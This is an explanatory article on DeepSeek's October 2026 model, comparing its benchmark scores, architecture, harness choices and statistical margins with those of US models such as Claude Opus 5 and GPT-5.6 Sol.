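# How DeepSeek's October 2026 model compares with US frontier models

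## What did DeepSeek release in October 2026, and which US models was it compared with?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, programs that generate text and computer code and, in recent versions, interpret images. On 17 October 2026 it released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (the "October model" below). The model has open weights, which means that anyone may download the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to them over the internet.

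The October model drew attention because it was small and cheap for its capabilities. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* attributed the attention to improvements that brought it closer to frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date. How close it came depends a good deal on which US models it is compared with and how the tests were run.

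### From the V4 preview to the October update

The October model was DeepSeek's sixth model release of the year. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | DeepSeek-V4 Preview | First versions of two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash |
| 31 July | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Finished version of the smaller model |
| 13 August | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Finished version of the larger model |
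| 21 August | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Experimental model that accepts images |
| 10 September | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | First model with a new architecture |
| 17 October | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update of the September model |

"DeepSeek-V4 Preview" was the April release, in which DeepSeek (2026) published the weights of both models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. July's finished version of V4-Flash had the same architecture and size as the preview. DeepSeek redid only its post-training, the later stage of training in which a company teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

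DeepSeek headed its October entry "Update". TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) also described the release as a new version of an existing model. The V4 preview from the spring was a different model with a different architecture, so verdicts on it don't apply to the October release.

DeepSeek uses "Flash" for its smaller, cheaper models and "Pro" for its larger ones. In September it introduced V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family, which did not yet have a V4.1-Pro. The Next Web reported in *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* that DeepSeek would send every V4-Pro request to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, but DeepSeek kept V4-Pro running "in response to user demand".

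### Why a model with 552 billion parameters can be cheap to run

The October model has the same design as the September model, which DeepSeek described in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model accepts text and images and produces text. Its context, the amount of material it can use at once, is one million tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "Cat" is probably one token, while "counterproductive" may take two or three. A million tokens is enough for several long novels or a large amount of program code. Companies also charge for model use by the token.

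The main part of DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 16 billion of them, or 3%, for each token it writes. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks six of them for each token; one more expert runs every time. The computation needed for a token grows roughly with the number of parameters used, so writing a token takes about as much computation as it would in a "dense" model with 16 billion parameters, which uses every parameter for every token.

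Processing the prompt takes even less compute, with about 8 billion active parameters per token. The network has 40 layers. As a model of this general type processes a prompt, each layer stores a compact record of every token, which the model uses later when it generates text. Normally each layer computes that record from its own input, so the whole prompt has to pass through every layer. In DeepSeek's model, the upper 20 layers instead compute their long-range records from the output of the twentieth layer. Most of the prompt can then skip the upper half of the network, which cuts the compute needed to process it by nearly half.

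The saving matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by using tools. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a command, the model gets new text to read, so over a long task it may read far more than it writes.

DeepSeek also shrank the stored records themselves, known as the KV cache. They take up 890 bytes per token in the fastest memory, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed, which comes to less than a gigabyte for a million-token prompt. An operator can therefore fit more conversations onto the same hardware and keep old text available for rereading without using much space.

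The model is still too large for a laptop. The router may select any expert at any time, so all of them have to stay loaded. A lookup table, which DeepSeek calls Engram, adds 196 billion parameters to the 552 billion. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. According to its deployment guide, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the files take up about 511 gigabytes and the model fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. In practice, "anyone can run it" means any organisation that can buy or rent such a server.

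DeepSeek published the October model's weights on the download sites Hugging Face and ModelScope under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell them if they keep the copyright notice. Other companies may therefore host the model and compete with DeepSeek on price.

### What changed between September and October

vLLM called the October release "a minor update". The architecture, the configuration file and the way the model splits text into tokens all stayed the same, and only the weights changed. New weights alone can still improve performance, though. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the July version of V4-Flash scored 50 on a combined index of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 40 for the April preview, and that the only difference between them was more post-training.

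DeepSeek (2026) said that it used reinforcement learning with self-feedback to train its October model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high reward. For ordinary programming tasks, the reward can come from automatic tests of the code. This time DeepSeek wanted the model to build whole projects from scratch, such as games and 3D scenes, and no simple test can measure whether a racing game is good. The model's own assessment of its work is presumably used for these projects, but DeepSeek named the method without describing it.

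DeepSeek's slogan for the result was "wish-driven programming". *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, explains that the user supplies a very brief request with little or no reference material, and the model returns a project that runs. DeepSeek's demonstrations included a 3D model of the Forbidden City and a recreation of the video game Portal 2. DeepSeek picked these examples itself, so they don't show how often such requests succeed.

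DeepSeek also reported that the October model finished tasks faster and with shorter outputs. Prices per token did not change, so tasks that took fewer tokens cost less. The company called the combination of higher scores and lower cost a "Pareto improvement", an economics term for a change that makes something better in at least one respect and worse in none.

### Terms needed to read the comparisons

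A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult academic questions that a model can each answer in a single reply. DeepSWE tests software engineering with agentic tasks, which the model has to carry out over many steps using tools. To fix a bug, it might search the files, read the relevant ones, change a few lines, run the tests, and try again if one fails. In one set of trials, DeepSeek allowed up to 500 rounds of this per task.

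A language model only produces text, so it needs a separate program, called a harness (DeepSeek also says "scaffold"), to turn that text into actions such as opening a file and to pass the results back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. The choice of harness affects a model's score. The September model solved 74.2% of DeepSWE's tasks with a simple harness called mini-SWE and 65.6% with Codex, though the weights were identical. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* pointed out that DeepSeek's headline figure was the best result from eight such set-ups, and advised anyone who works with Codex to expect a score at the bottom of the range.

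Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks, in the form of intermediate text, before it answers. DeepSeek trained the September model on a scale from 1 to 100. During training, it subtracted a penalty for long reasoning from the model's reward, and this penalty shrank exponentially as the requested effort rose. The model therefore learned to be brief at low effort but could explore and check its work at high effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that increasing effort from 25 to 100 raised the DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2% and used roughly two and a half times as many output tokens.

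DeepSeek's own service offers this scale as three levels: low (50), high (75) and max (100). But when people run the downloaded weights with vLLM, "high" means 50. Two testers could therefore both report a score at "high" even though they tested the model at different settings.

Most of the scores are Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt. Because a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck, testers often run each task several times and average the results. DeepSeek used eight runs per task when it compared harnesses on DeepSWE. For ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, DeepSeek reports Pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This is an easier standard, so the ZeroBench score isn't directly comparable with the Pass@1 scores around it.

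### The American models on the market

When DeepSeek launched the September model, it published a table comparing the model with two American ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other outside models in the table, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are Chinese. Both American models were expensive and capable, but neither was at the very top of the market. DeepSeek acknowledged this in the conclusion of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, where it named Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra as examples of top-tier models and conceded that a gap remained on the hardest tasks.

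| Model | Company | Place in the market | On sale by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Flagship | Early September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Flagship | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | High price, below the flagship | 10 September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | High price, older generation | 10 September 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | Lower price | 10 September 2026 |
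| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Lower price | 10 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Google | Lower price | 10 September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | Lowest price | 10 September 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra's date is the only launch date, and DataNorth places it about a week before the September model's release. Most of the other dates come from a price comparison published on 10 September in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026), so those models were on sale by then and may have launched well before. Any models that American companies launched in the five weeks between that comparison and the October release would add to the list.

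By Franzen's figures, a million tokens of output cost $25 from Claude Opus 5, $3.75 from Gemini 3.8 Flash and $1.20 from GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek's prices are at the bottom of that range, but it compared its model with American models from near the top. That bold choice explains much of the attention, but it left out of the table the American models that a buyer on a small budget would compare with DeepSeek's.

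GPT-6 Astra is the more serious omission. DeepSeek had a fair excuse for leaving it out of the table in September, since OpenAI had released it only about a week earlier and a full round of agentic tests takes time. By 17 October, Astra had been on sale for about six weeks. Any claim that the October model rivalled the best American systems needs a comparison with Astra, and a result against GPT-5.6 Sol is no substitute.

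## What did DeepSeek's own benchmark results show?

By DeepSeek's own figures, the October model beat both US models in its table, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at software engineering and at automating office work. It came between them on difficult command-line tasks and trailed both on academic questions answered without tools. DeepSeek also published a chart that included stronger US models, but only for one benchmark.

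### What the main benchmarks test

In DeepSWE v1.1, made by the company Datacurve, the model receives existing code and a written request to change it. It works in a Linux container, where it can run commands without affecting anything outside. The score is the share of tasks for which the finished code passes the benchmark's checks. DeepSeek took its headline score from the mini-SWE harness because the official set-up uses it.

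Terminal-Bench, started by researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests how well models work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Each task has a written instruction, a container with the necessary files, and a set of tests that check only the container's final state, so the model can use any method. Early versions included tasks such as building the Linux kernel from source code and setting up a web server. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks.

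DeepSeek reported results on versions 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0 of the benchmark. Version 4.0 separates strong models from weaker ones much better than version 2.1 does. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all scored 88% or 89% on version 2.1, but their scores ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% on version 4.0.

Humanity's Last Exam comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* says it has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. Some questions include an image. Every question has one correct answer, either an option from a list or a short phrase or number, and graders compare the model's final answer with it. DeepSeek reports results both without tools, when the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and with tools, when it can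 also look things up or run calculations.

ZeroBench has 100 questions about images, chosen because no model could answer them when the benchmark was released in early 2025. A question may combine several steps, such as reading rotated text, counting objects and calculating with the results. DeepSeek let the models use tools here too.

### The October scores

DeepSeek published its October results as an image of a table. vLLM's deployment guide, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, repeats the scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam. Three more appear in a Brazilian news article, *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 supera GPT-5.5 Sol* (Rockweew, 2026). Its headline misnames GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model card for the September model, also titled *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, has a table with counterparts to four of these five scores. The other models' scores below come from that card. All figures are percentages.

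| Benchmark | October model | September model | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 77 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.3 | 31.2 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| AutomationBench | 60.5 | 54.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.6 | 36.8 | 43.5 | 42.0 (text only) | 44.5 | 56.3 |

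Rockweew quotes rival scores of 74% on DeepSWE and 50.3% on AutomationBench, which match Opus 5's scores in September. DeepSeek apparently reused at least those two scores.

Rockweew's remaining figure is 72.1% on "Apex Bench", against 65.8% for a competitor the article doesn't name, so it can't be used for a comparison with a particular US model. The September table includes a mathematics test called MathArena Apex, but no model in it scored 65.8%, so the two may be different benchmarks.

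The September table had fifteen other rows. According to TechNode, the October update improved reasoning, coding, agent tasks and visual understanding, so these older scores probably understate the October model's performance. They are still the best guide to its strengths and weaknesses on those tests.

| Benchmark | Ability | September model | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
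| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 90.6 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command-line work | 30.0 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 34.4 | 43.3 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a complete code repository | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 75.3 |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs | 20.3 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 37.0 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Competitive programming | 3471 | — | — | — | — |
| MathArena Apex | Competition mathematics | 65.6 | 65.6 | — | — | — |
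| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.9 | 92.9 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 93.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 63.9 | 59.8 | 62.5 | — | 63.6 |
| Agent's Last Exam | Agentic tasks | 31.8 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 28.6 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing software flaws | 88.1 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 84.5 | — |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Software security | 62.8 | — | — | 74.3 | — |
| ExploitGym | Turning flaws into attacks | 15.3 | — | 15.0 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
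| Chartography, with tools | Reading charts | 78.9 | 68.1 | — | 79.9 | 84.0 |
| BabyVision, with tools | Basic visual perception | 89.6 | 85.7 | — | 88.9 | 94.1 |
| ZeroBench, with tools | Hard visual reasoning | 49.0 | 41.0 | — | 53.0 | 52.0 |

### Coding and command-line work

The October model's biggest known gain was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it solved over a third more tasks than the September model. That gain put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and narrowed its gap with Opus 5 from 20.6 points to 9.5.

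On DeepSWE, the score rose by only about three points from the September model, which had led Opus 5 by 0.2 points. In a different table of the same model card, DeepSeek treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as equivalent, and by that standard the September model had only tied Opus 5. A three-point lead is harder to dismiss, though its meaning still depends on how DeepSeek tested the two models.

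The Flash line had improved even faster over the summer. The V4-Flash column in the model card evidently shows the July version, since its 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 matches the figure *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives for that version.

| Benchmark | V4-Flash, July | V4.1-Flash, September | V4.1-Flash-1017, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 77 |
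| AutomationBench | 37.7 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

DeepSeek attributed the post-training part of September's improvement to data. It kept its existing training methods and applied them to a much larger supply of agent tasks and practice environments, which it generated automatically. The new model was also nearly twice the size of V4-Flash and had a different architecture, so the data can't explain all of the improvement. But the pattern of gains fits DeepSeek's account. Between July and September, the score on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose by 1.3 points, while the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 more than quadrupled.

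Building software from scratch was a weak point for DeepSeek's September model. On NL2Repo-Bench, which tests whether a model can build a complete repository from a written description, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 7 points but trailed Opus 5 by 11. On ProgramBench, which measures the share of programs a model gets almost right on its first attempt, it scored 20.3% and Opus 5 scored 37.0%. DeepSeek then aimed its October training at this kind of work, but its demonstrations don't measure how much of the gap to Opus 5 it closed.

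### Office work and other agentic tasks

The October model's clearest lead over the US models was on AutomationBench, where it scored 10 points higher than Opus 5 and nearly 15 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead over Opus 5 more than doubled in five weeks. The October model still failed about four in ten of the benchmark's tasks.

The September model also led both US models on Agent's Last Exam, by 3.2 points over Opus 5 and 5.1 over GPT-5.6 Sol. No model in the table completed a third of those tasks. DeepSeek ran its September tests on both benchmarks with their official scaffolds, so these two leads don't come from a harness designed around its own model. Several of its coding scores may have benefited from such a harness.

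### Knowledge and reasoning

Humanity's Last Exam without tools was the only one of the four tests on which the October model trailed both US models. The model gained 5.8 points, or about 145 more correct answers out of 2,500. It came within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol but was 13.7 points, or more than 300 questions, behind Opus 5. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also scored slightly higher. GLM-5.3's 42.0% is not quite comparable because it covers only the questions without images. Those seem to be easier, since the September model scored 39.1% on them and 36.8% on the full exam.

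With tools, the September model scored 63.9% and Opus 5 scored 63.6%, which is a tie by DeepSeek's own standard. Tools added 27 points to the September model's score but only 7 to Opus 5's.

This suggests that the model trails Opus 5 mainly in recalling facts, and less in reasoning about them. DeepSeek's older V4-Pro is a useful check because it was much larger and had more room to store facts. V4-Pro scored higher than the September model on the text-only exam without tools (42.7% to 39.1%), but lower with tools (60.0% to 63.9%).

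DeepSeek also tested both models before post-training and found the same pattern. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, V4-Pro answered 55.2% correctly and V4.1-Flash 42.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam that requires more reasoning, V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher, at 74.1% against 73.5%. V4.1-Flash's weaker factual recall should therefore matter less when it can search the web than when it relies on memory.

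GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and all the models scored near the top of its range. The September model trailed the two American models by 2.5 and 3.2 points, or only five or six questions. DeepSeek listed no scores for the American models on Codeforces or MathArena Apex. The September model's Codeforces rating of 3471 was higher than those of DeepSeek's previous models, but it doesn't show how the model compares with Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

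### Security and vision

In security, the September model did well at reproducing known software flaws and much worse at exploiting them. The Next Web noted that it beat every rival with a listed score on CyberGym, though DeepSeek gave no result for Opus 5. On ExploitGym, which requires turning a flaw into a working attack, it scored 15.3%, less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol also led by 11.5 points on SEC-Bench Pro.

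Opus 5 beat the September model on all three visual tests, by between 3 and 5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was closer, leading by 1 point on Chartography and 4 on ZeroBench, where each point is one question, and trailing by 0.7 on BabyVision. An update like October's could close gaps this small, particularly as DeepSeek named visual understanding among the areas it had improved.

### The DeepSWE chart

Along with the October table, DeepSeek published a chart that plots DeepSWE scores against cost per task, measured with the mini-swe-v2 harness. The chart includes three American models that are not in the table: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic. The October model scored higher than all three, at about 77%.

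This was a much bolder comparison than the one in the table, and it came only five weeks after DeepSeek had conceded a gap to Astra and Fable 5. But the chart covers only DeepSWE, which is one of DeepSeek's best benchmarks. In September, DeepSeek's model matched Opus 5 on DeepSWE but trailed it on difficult agentic work, solving 31.2% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 compared with Opus 5's 51.8%. Beating Astra on DeepSWE is therefore weak evidence that the October model is the more capable of the two.

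### Where it matched the US models and where it fell behind

Fourteen rows of the September table have scores for both American models. The September model led both on four rows (DeepSWE, AutomationBench, Agent's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.1), beat one of them on two and trailed both on eight. The four October scores change only one of these results, putting the new model ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the other ten results did not change, the October model led both on four rows, beat one on three and trailed both on seven. The actual count may well be better, because some of the September gaps were narrow.

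However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not equally hard to beat. The tally below also includes rows with a score for only one of them. It uses October scores for the four benchmarks that have them and September scores for the rest.

| US model | Rows compared | DeepSeek ahead | DeepSeek behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

DeepSeek's model was roughly equal to GPT-5.6 Sol, though stronger at office automation and weaker at attacking software. Opus 5 was better than DeepSeek's model overall. Except on AutomationBench, DeepSeek's model never beat Opus 5 by much more than 3 points. Opus 5 won by more than 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Terminal-Bench 3.0, NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench, and by 9.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSeek's model scored close to Opus 5 on DeepSWE and on questions it could research, but much lower on answering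 from memory, building programs from scratch and completing the hardest terminal tasks.

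## How were DeepSeek's comparisons made, and what can they support?

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks and the models to compare against, and it tested its own model. Many decisions were therefore made by a company with a stake in the outcome, and several of them could change a score by more than the 3 or 4 points by which the October model led on DeepSWE. American companies publish similar tables when they launch their models.

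### The opponents

By mid-October, both American models in DeepSeek's main table, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had successors. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI dated 1 October, already lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. On this test, Opus 5.5 scored 3 points above Opus 5, but GPT-6 Sol scored 2.6 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping Opus 5 in the table therefore probably made DeepSeek's model look better by comparison, while keeping GPT-5.6 Sol may have made no difference. Reusing September's comparison models also has an innocent reason, since it lets readers see what the update changed.

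The main table had no Gemini model. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a collection of published scores, lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% on Datacurve's public leaderboard, about the same as the 74.0% for Opus 5 in DeepSeek's table. Including Gemini 3.8 Flash would have shown readers that an inexpensive model could already match Opus 5 on DeepSWE before the October release. But it would also have given DeepSeek an easy win on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a leaderboard for that benchmark, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.1%, less than half of the October model's 42.3%. So DeepSeek doesn't seem to have omitted this model to avoid defeats.

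The newest American flagships appear only in the DeepSWE chart, and the three that DeepSeek chose were not the American models with the highest published scores on the test. LLM Reference recorded developer-measured scores of 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 12 October and 77.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 17 October. DeepSeek could hardly have included the Gemini score, which appeared on the day of its own release, and it had only five days to add Meta's. Although differences of 1 or 2 points mean little, the highest score on DeepSeek's chart was not the highest that any company had reported.

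### Harness, effort and other test conditions

DeepSeek's September model card, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces, lists the harness for most of the agentic benchmarks, but not for CyberGym, ExploitGym or Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

| Benchmarks | Harness used for DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0, NL2Repo-Bench, ProgramBench | DeepSeek Harness, "Minimal" mode |
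| DeepSWE | mini-SWE |
| SEC-Bench Pro and the three visual tests | Claude Code |
| AutomationBench, Agent's Last Exam | The benchmark's official scaffold |

DeepSeek's lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 depended on the choice of harness. Its headline score was 90.6%, slightly ahead of Opus 5 (89.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (88.8%). The same card reports results from eight harnesses, and in six of them the September model scored below both American figures. It scored 88.0% with Claude Code, 84.1% with Codex, and 85.8% with DeepSeek's own harness in "Standard" mode.

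DeepSeek's choice of harness is easier to defend on DeepSWE, because mini-SWE is the official harness. According to the research group Epoch AI, every current entry on the public leaderboard uses it. The programmer Simon Willison says of another coding benchmark, which gives every model the same system prompt, that this is important for a fair comparison but leaves the quality of the different harnesses unmeasured. That matters to anyone choosing a product. The September model scored 4.4 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE, whereas Anthropic presumably designs Claude Code to get the best out of its own models. A programmer who works in Claude Code therefore can't assume that the October model's lead over Opus 5 would carry over.

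The comparison between September and October is also slightly uncertain, because DeepSeek called the harness "mini-SWE" in September and "mini-swe-v2" in October. If these were different versions, part of the three-point gain may have come from the change in harness.

DeepSeek ran its model at maximum reasoning effort. In a copy of the model card on AMAImedia's download page, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, the heading of the comparison table includes "Max reasoning effort", which suggests that the rivals' scores are also for their highest settings. That would make the comparison fair, because effort can change scores substantially. According to LLM Reference, Anthropic measured one of its own models at 57.7% on DeepSWE with low effort and 68.8% with maximum effort. But many users will choose a lower setting. vLLM's guide, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, cites DeepSeek's technical report as finding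 that effort levels of 60 to 80 recover most of the accuracy with well under half the tokens. The published scores therefore describe the model at a setting that makes sense mainly for hard tasks.

DeepSeek's tests had generous length limits, with a context of one million tokens and, in the harness trials, up to 500 steps per task. The step limit probably affected few attempts, since models on Datacurve's leaderboard in June averaged between 70 and 149 steps. The large context may have helped more, because the official rules count an attempt that overflows the context window as a failure. But it is a feature of the model that users also get.

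### Where the rivals' scores came from

In the footnotes to its table, DeepSeek explains how it tested its own model but doesn't say who tested the others. At least two of the other scores look copied. DeepSeek lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same score that OpenAI reported, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). It lists the same model at 34.4% on version 3.0, which matches the score that the benchmark's makers give on the Terminal-Bench website for the model running in Codex.

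Copying of this kind is fair to the rival. In the second case, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the benefit of OpenAI's own harness, just as DeepSeek's model had the benefit of DeepSeek's. But nobody held the other conditions constant, and small differences in set-up can noticeably change scores. R&D World lists two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for each of three Claude models, one reported by OpenAI and one from Anthropic's harness. The two scores differ by 0.9 points for Claude Fable 5, 3.7 for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. A gap of less than about 4 points between scores from different laboratories may therefore reflect only how each laboratory ran the test.

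DeepSeek's table lists the American models at 73.0% and 74.0% on DeepSWE. Datacurve's website displays whole percentages, so DeepSeek may have taken both scores from there. If it did, the American models were run with the same harness as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek evidently took Kimi K3's score from somewhere else, because it lists 67.5%, a point below the leaderboard's 68.5%.

### How much of a lead could be chance?

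DeepSWE has 113 tasks. With a different 113 tasks of the same kind, every model's score would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the October model, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/113) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 69% to 85%. Opus 5's 74% is well inside that range.

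Comparing two models takes another step, because both scores are uncertain. If the models had taken separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.0² + 4.1²) = 5.7 points, and a lead would have to exceed 11 points to be convincing. But they took the same tasks. If the set happens to contain many easy ones, both scores go up and the difference between them barely changes. The formula for this paired comparison subtracts the variation that the models share:

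SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across the tasks. It is 0 if one model's success on a task gives no information about the other's, and 1 if their results match perfectly. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 for illustration, the standard error falls to 4.0 points and a lead has to exceed about 8 points.

A three-point lead on DeepSWE is only three or four of its 113 tasks, which could be due to chance. Suppose the October model solved 12 tasks that Opus 5 failed, and Opus 5 solved 8 that the October model failed. A fair coin tossed 20 times often gives a split of 12 to 8.

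The table applies the same calculation to several of DeepSeek's comparisons. A plus sign means DeepSeek's model led. The Terminal-Bench rows use September scores, and the 2.1 row assumes 89 tasks, the number in version 2.0.

| Comparison | Tasks | Gap (points) | 95% margin, ρ = 0 | 95% margin, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, against Opus 5 | 113 | +3.0 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| DeepSWE, against GPT-5.6 Sol | 113 | +4.0 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
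| Terminal-Bench 2.1, against Opus 5 | 89 | +1.5 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, against Opus 5 | 74 | −13.3 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools, against Opus 5 | 2,500 | −13.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools, against GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,500 | −1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

None of DeepSeek's leads in the table is convincing, and some of its deficits aren't either. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has so few tasks that the 13.3-point deficit there is convincing only if the models' results are correlated. The deficit to Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam is beyond doubt.

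These margins are somewhat too wide where a score averages several attempts at each task, as on the public leaderboard, which uses four. But averaging can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. A reader who cares only about these 113 tasks needs to consider only the variation between runs, for which Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports margins of 1 to 6 points. If two models each have a margin of 2 points, the margin on their difference is 2.8; if each has a margin of 4, it is 5.7. By this more lenient standard, a three-point lead would exceed the margin in the first case but not in the second.

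Datacurve also retested ten combinations of model and effort level when it revised the benchmark in June. It had repaired some of the tasks and changed how it ran and graded the agents. Five of the ten scores moved by 3 points or more, including one that moved by 9. The October model's lead over GPT-6 Astra is similar in size, at about 3 points. That lead compares DeepSeek's figure for its own model with the 74.1% that Datacurve's leaderboard showed for Astra in September.

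Snorkel AI reports a margin of error of 3.8 points for a score of 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Scores nearer 50% have slightly larger margins, so the difference between two models should have a margin of around 6 points. The October model's 2.4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore too small to show which model is better. Opus 5's 9.5-point lead over the October model and the October model's 11-point gain over its predecessor both look real.

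DeepSeek's safest lead is on AutomationBench. Its 10.2-point lead over Opus 5 would exceed the 95% margin of error if the benchmark had at least about 180 tasks, or about 90 if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is larger and would exceed the margin with about half as many tasks.

### Tuning and leaked test questions

A model can also score well because its developer trained it for the test. The mildest form of this is training for a particular harness. DeepSeek announced that it had optimised the October model for its own DeepSeek Harness and for two Tencent products, CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, "and more". This is sensible and benefits people who use those tools. But DeepSeek's September Terminal-Bench scores came from the DeepSeek Harness, and such scores may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Vals AI (2026) measured 74.5% for the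 September model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 points below DeepSeek's own result. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 3 to 5 points lower on Vals AI's leaderboard than in DeepSeek's table. Vals AI tested DeepSeek's model at high effort, one level below the maximum, which may explain part of the difference.

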